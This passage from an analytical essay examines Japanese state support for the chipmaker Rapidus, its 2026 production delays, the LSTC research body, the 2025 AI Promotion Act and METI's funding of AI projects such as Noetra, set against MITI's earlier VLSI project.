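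Private companies have invested much less. Thirty-two companies, including Canon, Fujitsu, NTT, SoftBank and Sony, invested 167.6 billion yen in February, more than the 130 billion Rapidus had expected. One of the 32 was the state-owned Development Bank of Japan. Rapidus (2026) put its paid-in capital after that round at 274.95 billion yen. Subtracting the 167.6 billion and the government's 100 billion leaves about 7.35 billion that the founders had paid in earlier.

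| Source of money, to June 2026 | Billion yen | Share |
|---|---|---|
| State research funding (approved ceilings) | 2,354.0 | 84.7% |
| State equity | 250.0 | 9.0% |
| Equity from 32 companies | 167.6 | 6.0% |
| Earlier equity from the founders | 7.35 | 0.3% |
| Total | 2,778.95 | 100% |

By these figures, the state has provided or promised nearly 94 percent of Rapidus's money, compared with less than half of the VLSI project's. The research money pays for contract work, so Rapidus, unlike the VLSI firms, does not have to repay it as a loan.

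Rapidus plans to invest more than 4 trillion yen in the 2 nm generation and at least 3 trillion in 1.4 nm and beyond, according to METI's summary of its business plan, *Rapidus株式会社の実施計画の概要*. The total of over 7 trillion yen compares with an earlier estimate of about 5 trillion, according to Kyodo News' *Japanese government to invest 100 bil. yen in chipmaker Rapidus* (2025). Rapidus hopes to raise about 1 trillion yen of private equity and more than 2 trillion in bank loans, partly with state guarantees. It expects positive operating cash flow from around fiscal 2029 and wants to go public around fiscal 2031.

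For fiscal 2027, METI planned to request another 150 billion yen for shares and was considering 300 billion more in research aid, according to Jiji Press' *Industry Ministry to Invest Additional 150 B. Yen in Rapidus* (2026). If both go through, public support will pass 3 trillion yen before Rapidus has sold chips in volume. The bank loans would also add to the state's risk, because taxpayers would bear the loss if Rapidus could not repay a loan the state had guaranteed.

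### How much control the state has

The state has paid for 59 percent of Rapidus's share capital, but in February it held only 11.5 percent of the votes. METI's advisory Industrial Structure Council recommended this arrangement when it approved the business plan in November 2025. Its report, *選定事業者の選定に係る答申について* (2025), limits the IPA's votes in normal times to those of the largest private shareholder plus one percentage point, and most of the agency's shares carry no vote. The council wanted managers to be able to decide quickly and worried that customers and investors might avoid a company that looked politically controlled.

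The IPA can convert its non-voting shares into voting ones if Rapidus is likely to become insolvent, if its main executives are unable to work for a long period, or if the company has broken the law, falsified its accounts or misled the government. The agency must first try to solve the problem by talking to the company, and the industry minister must agree to the conversion.

In February, before the second share purchase, the limit on the IPA's votes in a crisis was 40 percent, according to Jiji Press' *Rapidus Gets 267.6 B. Yen in Public, Private Funds* (2026). Since these votes can rise in line with the IPA's shareholding, the limit should now be close to 60 percent, the figure Asia Business Daily's *Japan Semiconductor Consortium Rapidus* had already cited from the Nikkei newspaper. Rapidus's finance chief has spoken of two thirds, enough to pass any shareholder resolution. Another 150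 billion yen from the state would take it past two thirds unless private investors also put in at least 25 billion.

The IPA also has a golden share, a single share that lets it veto thirteen types of decision, including dissolving the company, mergers, issuing new shares, and selling or licensing core technology. If shareholders cannot agree on directors, new shares or a stock market listing, the agency may decide after consulting them.

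METI's strongest regular control is over the payments. Outside experts review the research before the ministry approves each year's budget, and the council asked for a progress report at least every three months. New share purchases need money from parliament and a fresh check that the plan still makes sense. METI's *第９回 次世代半導体等小委員会* (2026) reports that the reviewers in spring 2026 were satisfied with Rapidus's progress in both chip manufacturing and packaging, and the ministry released the full 631.5 billion yen.

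A threat by METI to stop funding Rapidus would be hard to believe, because the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, has called it a national project that must succeed. The council tested the plan against slower yield improvement, falling prices and lost customers, and found that Rapidus could still become profitable in each case if the state and private investors supplied the extra money.

### The delay of late 2026

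On 10 November 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Rapidus had not yet made a working SRAM cell and was at least several months behind. Rapidus had needed a working cell by the summer to keep to its schedule, according to the summary in 金融界's *日本2nm，悬了！* (2026). Shilov (2026), in *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, notes that Rapidus has shown working transistors, but combining them into memory cells appears to be considerably harder.

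The company did not address the SRAM report directly. A spokesperson said it was still working towards mass production in the second half of fiscal 2027 and its research was confidential, according to EconoTimes' *Rapidus Says It Is Still Targeting Fiscal 2027 Mass Production* (2026).

Three weeks later, on 3 December, Rapidus split its production schedule. It still plans to start making standard chips between October 2027 and March 2028, but high-performance chips for AI data centres will follow in fiscal 2028 or later. *Rapidus Delays Mass Production of High-End AI Chips to 2028* (Faisal, 2026) cites Nikkei's explanation that the company had planned two design kits for fiscal 2026, one for uses such as cars and robots and one for AI data centres. The data-centre kit needs more work because customers keep asking for more.

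Customers' demands probably rose, but they are unlikely to be the whole reason. Nikkei also reported that the memory cells were clearly behind schedule and that Rapidus had trouble with the techniques it needs for stable mass production, according to 环球网's *研发卡壳，日本“芯片国家队”推迟出货* (2026). AI processors use a lot of SRAM, so weak memory cells would be a serious problem for them. But the standard chips need SRAM too, so the new schedule gives Rapidus no extra time to get a basic cell working.

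The decision also reverses Rapidus's plan to win orders for AI data centre chips first and supply cars and robots later. If the most demanding and presumably most profitable customers now have to wait, the target of positive operating cash flow around fiscal 2029 looks optimistic. METI's spring review took place before the SRAM deadline passed, so the review for fiscal 2027 will be the first test of whether a missed milestone affects funding.

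### Who would buy the chips

Rapidus told METI in April 2026 that it was talking to more than 60 companies and had reached the stage of rough price estimates with about ten, according to METI's *Rapidus株式会社の事業の進捗状況について* (2026). Koike expected announcements from customers in the second half of the year. In July, *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) still found no customer that had committed to buying in volume.

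Sceptics doubt that this will change soon. A company designing a 2 nm chip spends a lot on the design before it sells anything, and cannot easily move that design to another foundry if the first one has poor yield. TSMC has decades of experience and started mass-producing 2 nm chips at the end of 2025, about two years before Rapidus plans to start. Rapidus also intends to go from 6,000 to 25,000 wafers a month within a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus targets mass 2nm chip production in 2027, quadruples capacity ramp up*. It would have to do this while still learning how to make the chips.

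Rapidus's prospective customers depend partly on METI funding. According to TrendForce, the ministry is giving Fujitsu up to 58.5 billion yen and IBM Japan up to 17.5 billion yen to develop AI chips, and both companies are expected to have Rapidus make them. Fujitsu is a shareholder and IBM supplies the technology, so their orders would be weak evidence that an independent buyer would choose Rapidus. Fujitsu is already receiving 2 nm chips for its next server processor, Monaka, through the American company Broadcom, but Rapidus cannot be the manufacturer because it has no volume production yet.

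Supporters answer that buyers may not have much choice. TSMC's existing 2 nm capacity for 2026 was reportedly sold out, and Rapidus estimates that world supply of such chips will fall 10 to 30 percent short of demand in 2030. METI notes that others forecast a similar gap. A customer that cannot get enough chips from TSMC might accept a less experienced supplier, especially one that delivers small orders quickly.

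This is a reasonable case, but the shortage may not last. According to METI's own briefing, TSMC was planning three more 2 nm factories in Taiwan, with a combined capacity of perhaps 45,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, and Samsung might raise its planned output in Texas from 20,000 to 50,000. These additions would total three or four times Rapidus's planned 25,000. Some may not be built, and demand for AI chips could grow faster than expected, but a supplier that arrives late runs a greater risk that the shortage will have ended.

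Security of supply is a reason to make advanced chips in Japan even without a worldwide shortage. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, and a blockade or war there would cut Japan off from parts its industry cannot replace. A Japanese foundry would then be worth far more to the country than the profits it earns. TSMC's plan to make 3 nm chips in Kumamoto weakens this argument somewhat, since Japan could get chips nearly as advanced as those Rapidus plans from a domestic plant run by a company that knows how to make them. Japan would still depend on that plant's Taiwanese owner for the technology, although Rapidus also depends on IBM.

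### LSTC

The Leading-edge Semiconductor Technology Center (LSTC), founded in December 2022, is responsible for most of the research beyond Rapidus's first products. Like the VLSI association, it is legally a technology research association, but only one of its founding members, Rapidus, was a chipmaker. The others were public research institutes such as RIKEN and AIST, and several universities, including Tokyo, Tohoku and Osaka. Tetsuro Higashi, a former head of the equipment maker Tokyo Electron, became chairman of both LSTC and Rapidus.

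In February 2024 METI awarded LSTC up to 45 billion yen for two projects. One is to design a 2 nm AI chip for devices rather than data centres, with the North American chip designer Tenstorrent. The other covers manufacturing techniques for chips beyond 2 nm. The award is more than the state lent the VLSI association, before adjusting for inflation, but less than 2 percent of what METI has approved for research at Rapidus.

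LSTC has only one chipmaker among its founders, so it should avoid the problem that weakened the consortia of the 1990s, whose members kept their best work from each other. But it relies on that chipmaker, Rapidus, to use its results. The VLSI association had five manufacturers that could use its research, and if one had failed the others would have carried on. If Rapidus fails, the only other company with firm plans to make chips anywhere near as advanced in Japan is TSMC, which does its own research.

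## The 2025 AI Promotion Act and the debate over METI's role

METI expects some of the demand for advanced Japanese chips to come from Japanese AI. In *半導体・デジタル産業戦略の今後の方向性について* (2026), a briefing for its council on chip and digital strategy, the ministry proposed starting with new AI services and robots, which would create a domestic market for such chips. METI therefore pays for AI development too, but it does not run AI policy. Parliament gave that job to the prime minister and the cabinet in Japan's first AI law, passed on 28 May 2025.

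### The AI Promotion Act

The AI Promotion Act's (2025) main economic aims are to keep the ability to develop AI in Japan and to make the country's AI industry more competitive. It also treats AI as important for national security. Its basic principles call for transparency to counter misuse, such as crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement. In its outline of the Act, the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister, says the aim is for Japan to be the friendliest country in which to develop and use AI.

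The Act places most duties on the state, which must support research, expand shared computing facilities and data sets, train specialists and write guidelines that follow international norms. The state must also fund this work, but the Act specifies no amount. Companies that develop, sell or use AI should try to use it to become more efficient and create new industries, and they must cooperate with the government's measures. The text does not mention foreign companies, but Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan* notes that debate in parliament suggested the Act also applies to them.

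Article 16 is the closest thing in the Act to a regulatory power. The government studies cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and can then give companies guidance and advice. The article also allows "other necessary measures", but the Act doesn't let the government demand a company's documents, order it to change a product, or penalize it, even for refusing to cooperate.

This is administrative guidance again, now with a basis in statute. In 1988 the GATT panel asked whether firms had sufficient incentives to comply with MITI's requests. By that test, article 16 probably influences some firms more than others. A Japanese start-up that hopes for state-funded computing power has good reason to take the government's advice. A large American AI company does not need the subsidy, so it would mainly weigh the risk of bad publicity, lost government contracts and a stricter law. Both remain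 subject to other laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.

The Act also created an AI Strategic Headquarters within the cabinet. The prime minister chairs it, the chief cabinet secretary and the minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member, so the industry minister is one of many members. The headquarters drafts an AI Basic Plan for the cabinet to approve and coordinates the ministries' work. The Cabinet Office handles the headquarters' administration.

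### What the government has done under the Act

The Act took full effect on 1 September 2025. Later that month, Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba and the cabinet held the first meeting of the headquarters to discuss a draft plan, as MLex reported in *Japan launches debate on AI Basic Plan under new AI Act*. On 19 December the headquarters adopted guidelines on the proper development and use of AI, and four days later the cabinet approved the first *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025). The government replaced it less than seven months later with *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), dated 14 July, explaining that AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks by themselves, had changed the situation.

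So far the government has mostly changed its own use of AI. It has rolled out a generative AI system called GENAI, in an effort it says involves 180,000 government employees. It has also strengthened the AI Safety Institute, which evaluates AI models. A draft of the first plan proposed doubling the institute's staff, according to Asia News Network's *Japanese government plans to double staff tasked with checking AI safety* (2025).

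Parliament's 2026 amendment to the privacy law may matter more to AI developers. It lets companies pass on personal data without people's consent if the recipient uses it only to develop AI or for similar statistical work. Unlike the AI Promotion Act, the amendment sets penalties for companies that break its conditions. The second plan calls for more agile studies under article 16 of the Act but names no company that has received advice.

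The government concedes in the same plan that Japan fell further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment during 2025. The Act can hardly have caused this, since it was in full effect for only the last four months of the year.

The plan names a lead body for each measure. Of the 78 measures, not counting two repeated entries, the Cabinet Office leads 42 and METI ten. But METI's ten, which include AI chips, data centres, robot manufacturing and a national AI model, are probably among the most expensive.

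### What METI controls

METI's influence over AI comes mainly from money, much of which the government promised before the Act existed. The 10 trillion yen framework of November 2024 covers both chips and AI. Ishiba ruled out funding it with deficit-covering bonds, which Japan issues to pay for ordinary spending. According to a journalist's question in METI's *Press Conference by Minister Muto (Excerpt)* (2024), the reported alternatives were other new government bonds, the sale of shares in the bank Shoko Chukin, and money returned from funds under METI's control.

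The extra budget for fiscal 2024 provided 991.6 billion yen for AI models and advanced chip technology, according to METI's budget sheet. Most of the money probably went to chips, since METI approved 802.5 billion yen for Rapidus alone in fiscal 2025.

GENIAC (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge) is METI's main programme for AI developers in general. Since February 2024 it has helped them get the computing power to train foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt for specialised uses. NEDO, the METI agency that runs GENIAC, pays for it from the research fund that also finances Rapidus. METI therefore decides how to divide this money between chips and AI models without going through the AI Strategic Headquarters.

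METI also helps set rules for AI. In April 2024, it and the communications ministry published voluntary guidelines for businesses that develop, provide or use AI. The headquarters has since adopted its own guidelines, and the government wants the ministries' guidelines to be consistent with them. METI has therefore lost some independence in setting rules, though it still controls its spending programmes.

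The largest of these projects in AI is a model for robots and factories. On 30 June 2026 METI announced 387.3 billion yen for the project, which a new company called Noetra leads, according to Jiji Press' *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project*. This funding covers only fiscal 2026, yet it is nearly thirteen times what the government lent the VLSI association over four years, before adjusting for inflation. The total could reach 1 trillion yen over five years, with later payments tied to progress, as Chen (2026) reports in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*.

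Noetra somewhat resembles the VLSI association's joint laboratory. SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda are its core members, and NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) puts the number of investors at 44. The member companies and AIST, the research institute that absorbed MITI's Electrotechnical Laboratory, lend it engineers. But Noetra's core members come from different industries, so they have less reason than the VLSI firms did to hide their best work from each other, though they may find it harder to agree on what the model should do.

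Noetra plans to start in fiscal 2026 with a model that reasons and follows instructions in Japanese. By fiscal 2028 it wants a model that handles text, images, video and audio together, and by fiscal 2030 one that accounts for physical properties well enough to be useful to machines. Noetra will release the trained weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, within Japan during the project, according to NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*. Other Japanese companies could then build on the model.

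METI has written fairly strict controls into the project. Its *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業 効果検証シナリオ* (2026) provides for quarterly check-ins with outside experts, who can recommend a change of direction. A more formal review every six months determines whether the next budget request or payment goes ahead, and METI's own governing board monitors the work.

The project's targets are weaker than its controls. When METI published the plan in April, it wanted 30 papers at major conferences in the first year, but had not yet decided how well the model should perform or how much private investment the project should attract. METI also wants 80 percent of the companies putting AI into robots and factories to use the model by fiscal 2030, but it counts only companies that receive a certain amount of state support. The ministry could meet that target by requiring companies to use the model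 in return for subsidies, even if no unsubsidised company wanted it.

### The growth strategy of July 2026

On 21 July 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's government adopted *日本成長戦略* (2026), a growth strategy that extends this kind of support far beyond chips and AI. It covers 17 strategic fields, from shipbuilding and drug discovery to anime, and 62 products and technologies within them. The government expects public and private investment in these to total more than 370 trillion yen by fiscal 2040, or roughly 25 trillion a year.

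The 370 trillion yen is a forecast rather than a budget. The responsible ministries calculated it after consulting leading companies and industry associations, according to the minutes of a June council meeting, and some products still had no estimate. Companies have some reason to be optimistic about their investment plans when the ministry asking may subsidise them. The second AI Basic Plan attributes about 102 trillion yen of the total to AI and chips, including 68 trillion for chips.

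The government has also set ambitious sales targets for chips made in Japan, of 15 trillion yen in 2030 and 40 trillion yen in 2040. For AI robots, it wants more than 30 percent of the world market by 2040, which it values at about 20 trillion yen.

To pay for its share, the government is changing how it budgets. Ministries can request money for strategic investment without the usual spending ceilings and plan it over several years. The fields most important to economic security get a separate account, which the government can fund with bonds that have a designated source of repayment, according to the strategy's official outline. These changes should suit METI, since a chip factory takes years to build and the ministry has had to rely on extra budgets.

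In November the government chose 28 of the 62 items as priorities, including chips and AI, and designated the next five years as a period of intensive investment. It intended to complete the implementation plan by the end of 2026, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Picks 28 Priority Items for 370-T.-Yen Investments* (2026).

### Is METI a pilot agency again?

Since 2021, METI has called its approach a "new direction" in industrial policy. In its account, MITI promoted particular industries, and later reforms largely confined the state to improving the conditions for markets. Under the new direction, the state starts from problems such as climate change or insecure supplies, and commits larger sums for longer to attract private investment. The growth strategy similarly describes a worldwide turn to a "new industrial policy" and argues that Japan's technology compares well with other countries'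 but its domestic investment is far too low.

This account overstates the break with MITI. A target of 30 percent of the world market for AI robots promotes a particular industry, whatever problem the robots are meant to solve.

There is good evidence that the ministry's influence has revived. METI has far more to spend on chips and AI than MITI had for the VLSI project, and it helps write the plans that the prime minister's council discusses. When the council's working group on AI and chips first met in February 2026, it worked from *第1回AI・半導体WG 事務局説明資料* (2026), a paper by the Cabinet Office and METI. METI's own strategy council had already discussed the direction of AI and chip policy. The Cabinet Office also borrows many of its officials from other ministries, so METI may have more influence there than the formal structure suggests.

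But a pilot agency in Johnson's sense also coordinates the other ministries, and METI does this for chips and some of AI, not for the whole strategy. The business magazine FACTA, in *連載･経済断影／金融市場を揺さぶる370兆円の成長戦略* (2026), describes the 62 items as a menu of what each ministry could offer, with something for everyone. The cut to 28 partly answers this criticism, but the list went to a council that Takaichi chairs. If Japan has a pilot agency today, the prime minister's office fits the description better than METI. Political leadership is not new, since the ruling party proposed the VLSI project's joint laboratory.

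The state's aims have changed as well. A developmental state puts growth first, whereas the 2026 strategy gives equal weight to "crisis-management investment", meant to protect Japan from economic pressure by other countries. MITI's projects were partly defensive too, as the fear of IBM in 1975 showed, but the VLSI firms still had to sell their chips at a profit. When security is the aim, losses alone no longer show that a project has failed, so a ministry can argue for continuing almost any project.

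Foreign companies are also far more important to METI than they were to MITI. MITI used its control over technology imports to strengthen Japanese firms in their dealings with foreign ones, while METI subsidises TSMC and relies on IBM's technology for Rapidus. Even Noetra, which is supposed to reduce dependence on foreign AI, plans to use about 27,500 processors from the American company Nvidia. The processors should start operating in June 2028, only about ten months before the end of the fiscal year in which the model for text, images, video and audio is due.

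Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, has a reasonable answer to part of this objection. He told Asia Times that a manufacturer whose production line depends on a foreign AI model might have to stop work if a change in foreign law cut off its access. Processors already installed in Japan would be harder to take away. They would give Noetra time in a crisis but not make it independent, because it would still need Nvidia for the next generation of processors.

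Other critics are more concerned with whether the state can stop funding a bad project than with who is in charge. The Dai-ichi Life Research Institute points to the accumulated losses of the Cool Japan Fund, a state-backed fund under METI's oversight that invests in exporting Japanese culture. It wants firm performance targets, exit plans and rules for repaying subsidies, and cites the American CHIPS Act and the France 2030 programme as models. The institute is not hostile to the strategy, and its chief economist, Toshihiro Nagahama, attended the July meeting that discussed it.

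The government's answer is to review the programmes regularly and change its support as circumstances change. However, it also intends to judge the 17 fields as a whole over the long term, rather than by the short-term success of each project. Any investor in risky technology has to accept some failures, but a ministry that keeps a failing project too long doesn't lose its own money, as a private investor would, and can point to the rest of the portfolio. The six-monthly reviews of Noetra are more useful as a check, because they can delay the next payment.

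Even good reviews depend on knowing what to aim for, which was easier in 1976, when the goal was to match IBM. METI has partly recreated that situation by asking Noetra first to match the freely available models that Japanese companies already use. After that, the ministry plans to revise the performance targets every year in line with international benchmarks. Annual revisions keep the targets from becoming obsolete, but they also tie them to other developers' progress. METI is counting on Japan's factory data to give Noetra an advantage over foreign developers, but neither the ministry nor the company has yet shown that it will.
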